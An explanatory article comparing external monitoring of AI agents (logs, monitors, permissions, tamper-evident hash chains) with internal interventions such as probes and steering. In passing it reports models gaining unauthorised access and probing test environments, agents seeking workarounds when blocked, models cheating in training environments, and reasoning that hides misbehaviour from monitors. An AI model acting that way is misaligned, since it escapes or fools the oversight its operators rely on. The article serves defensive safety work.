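# Monitoring what AI agents do versus intervening inside the model: how the two approaches to risk compare

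## Where a safeguard can act: outside the model or inside it

An AI agent is a language model that has access to tools and runs in a loop, so it can take many actions with little supervision. Agents search the web, write and run software, make purchases and answer customers' messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) singles out one way agents differ from earlier generative AI, which is that they can act directly on the systems they connect to. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which does harm only if somebody relies on it, an agent's wrong command takes effect by itself.

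Engineers can try to prevent such harm from outside the model by recording what the agent does, checking it and limiting what it may do. They can also work inside the model by changing the computations or stored numbers that produce its behaviour. A third practice, between these two, is to read the model's internal state without changing it. Developers usually layer several safeguards, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes as defence-in-depth. The layers are still worth comparing because they need different access to the model, expose different information about people and fail in different ways.

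### How an agent works

A language model extends text one token at a time. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the process.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it computes, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular text, with a new list for every token at every layer. Changing one word in a customer's message changes the activations but not the weights.

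No model can send an email by itself. It needs tools and code that connects it to them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this code works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The code assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the code runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of calls.

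The model only produces text, and a separate program carries out the actions the model requests. That program can block an action before it happens.

Each pass through the loop can also leave a record. A log is a time-stamped record of the agent's actions and their results. A transcript is the full text of a run, including instructions, tool calls, tool results and any written reasoning the company keeps. The transcript can be longer than the text the model is working from, because every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once. When a Codex conversation grows too long, for example, the software replaces the earlier material with a shorter substitute. A company that wants the whole transcript has to keep its own copy.

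Either the developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which runs an agent built on it, may hold such records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, monitoring and logs, points out that a deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. The provider of a single tool sees only the calls to that tool.

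### A file on its way to the wrong address

Suppose an insurance company runs an AI customer-service agent. A customer asks the company to send her file to her solicitor and gives the firm's name. The agent searches the company's contacts and finds two firms with similar names. The model then produces a tool call that would email the file, including her medical history and bank details, to the wrong firm.

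Errors like this are common. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 valid data breach notifications in 2025, and almost half came from correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. Agents make similar errors. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission system in its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

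People could notice or stop the misdirected file at many points. Before the conversation, the developer could train the model to ask when a name matches two contacts, and the deployer could give the agent a mail tool that accepts only addresses on the customer's own record. During the run, a monitor could check the search result with its two similar names. A monitor is a rule, program or model that reads an agent's activity and raises an alert or blocks an action. While the model computes its next step, engineers could examine its activations for signs of trouble, or adjust them to make the model more cautious. Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model could flag a line such as "two matches, the first looks right."

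When the agent then calls the email tool, a program could compare the address with the customer's record or hold the email until an employee approves it. After the email is sent, the log still shows when it was sent, to whom, and what it contained. The company can use the log to warn the customer and ask the recipient to delete the file, but it cannot take the file back.

Approval by an employee can be among the weakest of these checks, even though it sounds like the safest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a throwaway environment, so they had less to lose than an employee handling real files. But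 they also did worse as sessions went on, and an employee who approves emails all day would face the same fatigue.

The wrong email could also have different causes. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action: the agent is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it with instructions planted in something it read, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. A mail tool that refuses unknown addresses works against all four. The cause matters more for a safeguard inside the model. A deception detector, for example, can't catch an honest mix-up between two law firms, because no deception is involved.

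### Two distinctions and four kinds of safeguard

These measures can be sorted by where they act. Some use only what enters or leaves the model, while others use its activations or weights. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish interventions on the AI system itself from systems external to it. They use road safety as an analogy, comparing the first to driver training and the second to traffic lights.

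Safeguards also differ in whether they only observe what happens or change it. A safeguard only observes if the agent would do exactly the same things, with the same results, without it. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations, illustrated here with the insurance company's agent.

| | Observing | Altering |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | Logs and alerts: the log records the email and its address, and an alert goes to an employee | Blocked actions and permissions: the mail tool refuses any address that is not on the customer's record |
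| Inside the model | Probes: a small classifier scores the activations while the model composes the tool call | Steering and weight changes: engineers shift the activations or retrain the model, so that it asks which firm the customer means |

External monitoring means logging, together with monitors that use only the model's inputs and outputs. A monitor that can block an action both observes and alters what the agent does. Internal reading means inspecting activations without changing them. Internal intervention means changing activations or weights to change behaviour. Steering adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats it as a broad family of methods.

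### Recall and false alarms

Every safeguard that has to tell harmful cases from harmless ones makes two kinds of error, and two numbers describe them. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases

false-alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

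Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff. The miss rate comes from far fewer cases, and one more miss would raise it by about two percentage points.

Recall and the false-alarm rate need to be considered together, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The rarity of the harm also matters. Suppose the insurance company's agent sends 100,000 emails, 20 of them to a wrong address, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It flags 18 of the 20 bad emails and about 400 good ones. Fewer than one alert in twenty is real, and someone has to review them all. Engineers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by raising the score at which the monitor flags a case, but this also lowers recall.

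### Why probes sit on the boundary

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether a property such as harmful intent is present. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how later work turned them into safety monitors. In both uses, the model's weights stay unchanged.

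A probe, like a log, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Running one requires the model's activations, as steering does, and a company that only exchanges text with a developer's server never receives them. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that some steering methods use a trained probe to get the direction they add to the activations. Reading and altering activations can therefore use the same machinery and differ only in whether anyone writes the result back into the model.

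Access to a model's activations can make monitoring more accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a text monitor. The probe reuses computation that the monitored model has already done, while the text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test runs and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The comparison included only one text monitor, and the probe was trained for exactly this task on over a million labelled passages, so the result doesn't show that probes are more accurate in general. Alfano and colleagues write that probes on their own have tended to perform worse than classifiers built from language models.

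A probe also depends on the model it was trained on. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), harmless updates to a model can shift a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. A rule about email addresses doesn't depend on the model, so the insurance company could replace its model and keep the rule.

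When a probe's score triggers a block, the probe reads the model's internal state, but the block happens outside the model. Such a system belongs in two cells, which is fine as long as it is clear which part does what.

### A chain-of-thought monitor, a system prompt and safety training

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is external, even though it examines the model's reasoning, because that reasoning is text that a second model can read without access to the first model's activations. The monitor may reveal an intention before the model acts on it, but the written reasoning may not contain the intention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls the method a unique opportunity but says it lets some misbehaviour through.

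Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the classifier that approves tool calls, so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the decision. It regards the two kinds of check as complementary. A deployer may also have less of the reasoning than the developer does. Codex, as Bolin describes, receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

The system prompt, the set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, is harder to classify as outside or inside the model. The insurance company's might include "never send a file to an address that is not on the customer's record". This instruction changes the model's activations but not its weights. Heyman and Vandeputte computed the difference between a model's activations with and without such instructions, and found a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. They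 describe prompting as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. Chan and colleagues likewise list both prompting and retraining as interventions on the system.

But by that reasoning, the customer's message is also an internal intervention, because every input changes the activations. The category is useful only if it is limited to cases where someone sets the activations or weights directly. A system prompt then counts as an outside measure that alters behaviour. It is weaker than a permission because it works only if the model follows it. In Codex, a message in the prompt describes which files and networks the agent may use, and a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running commands, enforces those limits for the built-in command tool. The sandbox does not cover tools from other providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

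Ordinary safety training is an internal intervention because it changes the model's weights. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on those ratings. The trainers judge behaviour from outside and don't need to know which weights changed or why. OpenAI names safety training and chain-of-thought monitoring as separate layers of its defences, but a developer can combine them by using what a monitor finds in the chain of thought as training feedback. The monitor then becomes part of an internal intervention, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the model may learn to conceal suspicious reasoning and still produce the unwanted output.

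Safety training also sets the baseline. A deployer who buys access to a trained model gets the developer's changes to the weights along with it, so the practical choice is rarely between an untouched model and an altered one. It is about what to add, and four questions bear on that:

- Coverage: what share of agents, actions and harms can the safeguard reach at all?
- Effectiveness: where it does reach, how much harm does it prevent, and how much harmless work does it disrupt?
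- Privacy: what does it allow the developer, the deployer or anyone else to learn about the people whose information passes through the agent?
- Acceptability: who has to agree to it, and who can check that it works as promised?

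## What an agent's log records and how it is tied to a person

When the insurance company learns that a customer's file has gone to the wrong law firm, its staff can check the agent's log to find out what happened, who is answerable for it, whether the agent had permission, and why it chose that address. If the log is well kept, they can establish what happened. They can tell who is answerable and whether the agent had permission only if the company linked its records to people and permissions in advance. They will find little more than clues about why the agent chose the address.

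### One record, field by field

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the span for running an agent. The table combines the two spans for the misdirected email, with invented values.

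| What the record should hold | Field | Value | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `start_time`, `end_time` | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07.114 and 10:42:07.630 | On every span |
| Agent and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | `mailer-04`, `2026-11-01` | On the agent's span, if available |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | `model-a`, `model-a-0917` | On the agent's span, if available |
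| Customer | `enduser.pseudo.id` | `c71f09` | If the company adds it |
| Organisation | The company's own field | Claims department | If the company adds it |
| Tool called | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `send_email`, `call_83` | Recommended on the tool's span |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | To: post@marsh-hall.example; attachment: file 20417 | If the company switches it on |
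| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Accepted for delivery | If the company switches it on |
| Permission relied on | The company's own field | Email tool, any address | If the company adds it |
| Parent task | `trace_id`, `parent_id` | `7e21`, `04` | On every span except the first, which has no parent |

The conventions list no agent or model field for the tool call's span. Those fields are on the span of the agent that made the call, so someone who finds only the email's record may be unable to tell which agent sent it. The agent's span also records the model the software requested separately from the model that responded, and an investigator needs the latter. The model's name doesn't identify the agent's version, because the company can change the agent's instructions or tools and keep the same model.

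OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the general list of field names for AI systems, has no field for the user or the permission. OpenTelemetry's *Enduser* has one field for an identifier such as a username and another for a pseudonymous identifier, which should be a random value with no direct link to the person's identity. It also had a field for permissions, with examples such as `write:files`, but OpenTelemetry has deprecated that field without naming a replacement. A company can add its own permission field, because a span accepts extra labelled values, but another company may choose a different label for the same thing. Anyone who combines their logs then has to work out which labels match.

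The most important gap is that the fields for a tool call's arguments and result are optional and off by default. OpenTelemetry warns that both may contain sensitive information. If the insurance company never switches them on, its agent log will show that `send_email` ran at 10:42:07 and finished without an error, but not where the email went or what it contained. Investigators would have to rely on the mail server's log, which may have kept the address.

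OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default, partly because of storage costs and privacy rules. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. The insurance company's engineers could then look for faults without reading customers' files, while a small incident team could still read the content. The convention has yet to define a common format for these references.

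Logs kept to find technical faults also differ in purpose from logs kept to hold someone to account. Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find a slow server but could easily miss the one email that someone later needs to investigate. A span's default status, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error, so a file emailed to the wrong firm would get the same status as one emailed to the right firm.

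### A trace across sub-agents

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents. Suppose the insurance company's main agent asks one sub-agent to find the solicitor's address and another to send the file. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, every span has an ID of its own and the ID of its parent, and all the spans of one task share a trace ID. Together they form a tree:

```
trace 7e21

01  invoke_agent service-desk             parent: none
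├── 02  invoke_agent contact-finder       parent: 01
│   │                                     returned: one address
│   └── 03  execute_tool search_contacts  parent: 02
│                                         result: two firms
└── 04  invoke_agent mailer               parent: 01
    └── 05  execute_tool send_email       parent: 04

to: the wrong firm
```

An engineer who saw only span 05, the last record, would probably take `mailer` for the source of the error and fix the wrong agent. The rest of the tree shows that `mailer` used the only address it received. The search had found two firms, and `contact-finder` passed on only one of them.

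The spans form a single tree only if each program passes the trace ID to the next. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a trace can cross process, network and security boundaries, so it could include a sub-agent run by another company if that company's software forwarded the ID and the company shared its spans. If the email waits in a queue until that evening, sending it may start a new trace, and engineers can link the two traces.

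Some sub-agents may never appear in the log. Chan and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script that calls a second model, the log may record only the command that ran the script.

### Why the infrastructure should write the record

The program that carries out the model's tool calls should write the log. If the agent wrote its own entry for the misdirected email, the entry would probably read "sent the file to the customer's solicitor", which would be an honest mistake. An agent acting on an attacker's planted instructions could write whatever the attacker wanted. The program that runs the call can copy the actual address from the call.

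The company also has to keep the log where the agent's tools cannot reach it. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to delete or edit files there, including the log. The company can prevent this by immediately sending each record to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

Even so, the program records only what passes through it. OpenTelemetry's automatic recording may not cover every tool, and the project encourages developers to add the missing ones by hand. A script that sends a hundred emails may also appear as a single tool call. For this reason, Chan and colleagues proposed that both deployers and tool providers keep activity logs. The deployer's log shows how a tool's results affected the agent's later behaviour, while the tool provider's log shows more clearly what the tool itself did.

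### What a hash chain exposes

People can tamper with a log too. An employee who set up the email tool badly might want to change the record afterwards, but a hash chain makes such an edit visible.

A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different string, and in practice nobody can find two texts that give the same string. Let r(i) be the i-th record in the log. Alongside it the log stores

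h(i) = H(h(i-1), r(i))

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the current record and on the previous hash, and therefore on every record before it.

As a toy example, let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the record, and keep the last three digits. The log has three records: 12 for the contact search, 30 for the email and 45 for closing the case. Starting from 0, the hashes are 12, 402 and 507. The company gives the last one, 507, to its auditor. If somebody later changes the email's record from 30 to 31, the hashes become 12, 403 and 538, and the last one no longer matches the auditor's copy.

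The auditor's copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log could change a record and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible break in the chain. A record is also protected only once the company has handed over a hash that covers it. If the company does this once an hour, somebody can still rewrite up to an hour of records.

Now suppose the email never produced a record. The log contains only 12 and 45, and its hashes are 12 and 417. The auditor receives 417, recomputes the chain and also gets 417. The match shows that nobody has changed the records since the handover, but not that they were complete or true when the software wrote them.

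The company needs a second source to find a missing record. If the mail server counted 100 messages from the agent and the log has 99 calls to `send_email`, one record is missing. The company can also set up the program to run each call only after storing a record of it. This prevents missing records for calls that go through the program, but not for emails the agent manages to send some other way.

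### Six proposals for making agents answerable

A customer number in a log identifies a person only if somebody checked who was behind the account. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for authenticating the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers.

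The table sets out this proposal and five others from the two papers by Chan and colleagues. Activity logs come from the 2024 paper, agent identifiers appear in both, and the other four come from the 2025 paper.

| Proposal | What it needs, and from whom | Limits the authors concede |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Deployers attach them to an agent's requests or outputs; websites and tool providers have to recognise them | Users can strip some kinds, thieves can steal others, and attackers can use them to choose targets |
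| Activity logs | Deployers and tool providers keep them, sometimes long after the agent has stopped | More detail costs more, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more about users |
| Identity binding | Someone authenticates the person or company; platforms ask for it | It collects user information, and less anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers |
| Certification | A user, deployer or auditor makes a claim about an agent; whoever deals with the agent needs a way to check it | Some properties may be impossible to verify, and certifiers can be incompetent or captured |
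| Incident reporting | People and agents that witness harm file reports; some organisation filters them and responds | Reports about anonymous agents may lack the facts to follow up, and attackers can file false ones |
| Reversal of actions | Banks, platforms and others who control the affected systems agree to undo an action | Some actions are irreversible, and easy reversal may make developers and users careless |

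An agent identifier has to point to one instance of an agent, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user with a particular history and set of tools. A product name is not enough, because the insurance company may have hundreds of instances running at once. Existing identifiers meet this need only in part. When an agent logs in to a service, for example, the access token ties its actions to an account there. But the token is specific to that service, so it cannot link those actions to what the same agent did elsewhere or to what its sub-agents did.

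Identity binding does not require making anyone's name public. The email to the law firm could carry an identifier that means nothing to the firm, while an intermediary holds the name and releases it when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues say that identity binding does not by itself decide how to divide liability. For the misdirected file, liability might be divided among the customer who made the request, the company that let the email tool send to any address, and the developer that trained the model.

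Certification has the most discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Evidence cited by Chan and colleagues suggests that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate, and a certificate for AI agents could attract the same kind of applicant unless someone also supervises the certifiers.

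Incident reports can supply information that even an improved company log would miss. If an agent emails a file to the wrong firm, the log ends when the email is sent. Only the recipient can see whether the file arrived and what the firm did with it, and the company may first learn of the error when that firm replies. Incident reports can also provide information about agents that people run on their own computers, where no deployer is monitoring them.

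Actions are easiest to reverse before anything has reached the outside world. The insurance company could hold outgoing files for ten minutes and let employees cancel them. To discourage carelessness, Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay a premium or part of the cost, as insurers do.

The proposals also differ in how many organisations must adopt them before they are useful. The insurance company can start delaying its own emails tomorrow, but an agent identifier is of little use to it until law firms, banks and other companies run software that recognises one.

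### Standards by late 2026

A common vocabulary for logs exists, but it is not yet stable. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were marked "Development" in that repository, which had no official release by 21 August. Companies can use them, but field names may change.

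The standards that could be used to identify agents are older than the current agents, and the open problem is how to combine them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list the candidates in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OAuth issues digital passes, called tokens, that carry access rights. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to confirm who someone is. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM automates the creation and removal of identities across systems. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, already relies on OAuth as its main method for authorising access.

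The draft asks more questions than it answers, including how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie an agent's action to a human authorisation so firmly that nobody can later deny it. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the insurance company's own agent but not an unknown agent that writes to the company on a customer's behalf.

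Comments on the draft closed in April 2026. By November, NIST had published a summary of the responses and was taking comments on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for super intelligence and replaces the draft's "AI".

Reporting incidents that involve agents and reversing agents' actions both have partial precedents. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, several civil-society organisations ran databases of AI incidents, and some AI companies paid people to report flaws. These programmes collected reports only from humans, and none committed a government or the industry to respond. Banks could already cancel fraudulent payments, and US law let consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, but neither arrangement was specific to agents.

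One reason not to rush an identity system for agents is that a weak one could last a long time. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed protocol is hard to replace once everyone depends on it, and they give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It lets any network announce a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, and networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version ever since.

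### Whether the agent had permission, and why it acted

The insurance company's email tool accepted any address, so the agent had technical permission to write to the wrong firm, although the customer had authorised it to write only to her solicitor. A permission field reading "email tool, any address" shows only that the system allowed the email. To find out whether the agent exceeded what the customer authorised, someone has to compare the call's arguments with her message, and the company may have stored neither.

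A narrower permission would make the agent safer and the log more informative. If the company issued a pass for one task and one confirmed address, an email to any other address would fail, and the log would show the refusal. But Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require. They also note that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer the user has no right to see, a problem that a list of permitted tools doesn't solve.

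A log gives the least information about why the agent acted. Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A log can record the purpose a user gave the agent, but not what in the model's computation led to one address rather than the other.

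The log can still help narrow down why the agent sent the email. Two similar names in the search results suggest a mistake. An instruction hidden in a document the agent had just read suggests an attack, but investigators can find it only if the company kept the document's text. A model pursuing its own goal could make the same search and send the same email as a confused model, and the two logs would be identical.

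Booth and colleagues consider asking the agent to log its intent. This would add a statement by the model, with the same weakness as any other account it gives of itself. OpenTelemetry's general list has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, but no separate field for the reasoning itself. The insurance company could therefore record that the model used fifty tokens to think about the address without recording what it thought.

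## How monitors turn a record into an alert or a blocked action

A log helps stop harmful activity only if a person or a program reads it, judges whether the agent's activity looks harmful, and acts on that judgement. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how a detection can trigger an automated safeguard or a review by a person.

The monitor may be a fixed rule, such as one that compares an email's address with the customer's record. A rule costs almost nothing to run, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A second language model can judge whether an attachment fits what the customer asked for, but each reading costs money and the model's mistakes are harder to predict. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a common choice of monitor. These models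 may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

How much harm a monitor can prevent depends largely on when it reads the record.

### Before the action runs

The program that carries out the model's tool calls can hold each call until a monitor approves it. When the insurance company's agent produces a call to `send_email`, the program passes the monitor the call and everything before it in the run, including the search result with its two similar names. The monitor returns a verdict, and the program either sends the email or refuses. Because the call hasn't run yet, the monitor can't examine its result, but it can still keep the file from leaving the company.

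Holding every call until the monitor has checked it delays even the harmless ones. If the monitor takes one second per call, a run of 300 calls takes five minutes longer. If an employee has to approve the calls, the agent may wait for hours. The company can limit the delay by holding only calls that could do damage, such as outgoing emails, and letting searches through.

Anthropic built a monitor of this type after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company reported three such incidents in July 2026 and traced the models' internet access to a mistake in the setup of an outside company's testing environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the classifier it then added to its own tests, which looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet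 access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Blocking the call prevents one action. Ending the task also matters because, as Anthropic warns outside testers, agents that cannot complete a task will often look for another way to do it. The alert lets a person find out whether the environment is faulty and whether other runs have the same fault.

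Ending the task also makes a false alarm expensive. Suppose a classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1% per call and its false alarms fall at random. The chance that it interrupts a harmless run of 100 calls at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

False alarms would probably cluster in unusual runs, so the classifier would interrupt fewer runs than if they were spread evenly. Even so, a monitor that ends tasks needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only sends a warning. That rate is easier to reach for a narrow target like escape attempts than for harm in general.

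### While the run continues

A live monitor reads actions and results as they arrive, while the agent keeps working. The results include details such as a mail server's confirmation that it accepted a message. The monitor can flag a misdirected email only after the agent has sent it, so its alert can help someone stop a second one but not the first.

The agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions, so any response comes after the harm has begun. Suppose a faulty contact list causes the agent to send 20 emails a minute to wrong addresses. The monitor raises an alert after 30 seconds and an employee responds ten minutes later, by which time 210 emails have gone out. If the alert pauses the agent automatically, only 10 go out.

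AISI added live monitoring after agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists this change alongside tighter controls on internet access and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests. Anthropic now asks for continuous monitoring from every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The monitor should cover the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and should alert a person and end the exercise if the run leaves the agreed scope.

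Testers also have to give the monitor that scope. Without it, the monitor could not distinguish a permitted attack on a practice server from a forbidden attack on a real one. The insurance company's monitor likewise needs the name of the solicitor the customer specified, because an email to the wrong firm would otherwise look ordinary.

### After the run has ended

A monitor that reviews stored transcripts has access to the whole run, which may show that an odd-looking step was harmless or that a series of ordinary steps added up to something harmful. The company can also return to old transcripts with a new question. Anthropic did this after the July incidents, when it ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests. In tests run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find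 faulty configurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

This kind of review doesn't slow the agent down, but the harm it finds has already happened. The insurance company might learn about the misdirected file the next morning, in time to warn the customer and fix the mail tool before the agent repeats the error.

A company that reads only some of its transcripts might never learn of a harmful action. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reads a random 5% of its transcripts and ten of them contain a harmful action, the sample has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of the ten.

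### A hundred harmful actions in a million

When harm is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the insurance company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

true alerts = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alerts = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An employee who spent two minutes on each alert would need 336 hours to read them all, about two months of full-time work.

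Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise 9,999 false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, since about one alert in twelve would then be real.

The company can get a similar effect by passing every flagged action to a second monitor and alerting an employee only if that monitor flags it too. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and only about 100 of the false ones. It also checks about 10,000 actions instead of a million, so the company can use a slower, more capable model for this stage. But the two monitors together miss 19 harmful actions, whereas the first alone missed 10. A company that most wants to avoid missing harmful actions can instead send an alert when either monitor flags an action.

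| Arrangement | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both of two independent monitors must flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both must flag, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Either of two independent monitors is enough | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

### When both monitors read the same text

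The improvement from 0.9% to 45% depends entirely on the word "independent". For a harmless action,

P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

If the two monitors are independent, the last factor is still 1%. But the harmless actions that the first monitor flagged are atypical. One might be an email that sends medical records to a new but correct address. If one monitor flagged that email, another that reads the same text probably will too. In the third row of the table, the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, and nearly all of the benefit disappears.

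Two monitors can also miss the same harmful action. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitors can miss misbehaviour when the model's written reasoning is the main evidence of it. If that reasoning looks innocent, a second monitor that reads it may miss the misbehaviour for the same reason as the first. Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. Two monitors that read the same transcript, and perhaps run on the same underlying model, may have holes in the same places.

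The two stages' errors are more independent when the stages use different evidence. The second stage could check the address against the customer's record, or an employee could phone the customer. Two monitors that both read an agent's reasoning have more in common than one that reads it and one that doesn't, such as Anthropic's permission classifier for its coding agent. A company can also measure the overlap by running both monitors on actions it knows to be harmless. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of these actions and the errors are independent, both would flag about one action in 10,000.

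### Human reviewers and published figures

A person often makes the final decision on an alert, and people dismiss true alerts as well as false ones. Anthropic saw this when it reviewed its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or allowed a model to cheat, and staff decided whether each flag was correct. They sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training for longer. By spring 2026, faults were also appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them.

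These faults were far more common than a hundred in a million. During a freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. Reviewers who dismiss true flags when faults are this common would probably do worse if 99 out of 100 alerts were false. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic's account of how it monitors its own agents at work is less specific. The company already reviewed stored transcripts from internal coding agents, put sandboxes or permission classifiers around the most autonomous kinds of internal use, and had an automated reviewer check changes to infrastructure code before they took effect. In August 2026 it extended transcript review to "most other forms" of internal work by agents built on its frontier models. The announcement doesn't give the percentage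 of activity covered, the number of alerts raised or the number of alerts that staff confirm. It refers readers to the company's August Risk Report for more detail about the coding-agent system.

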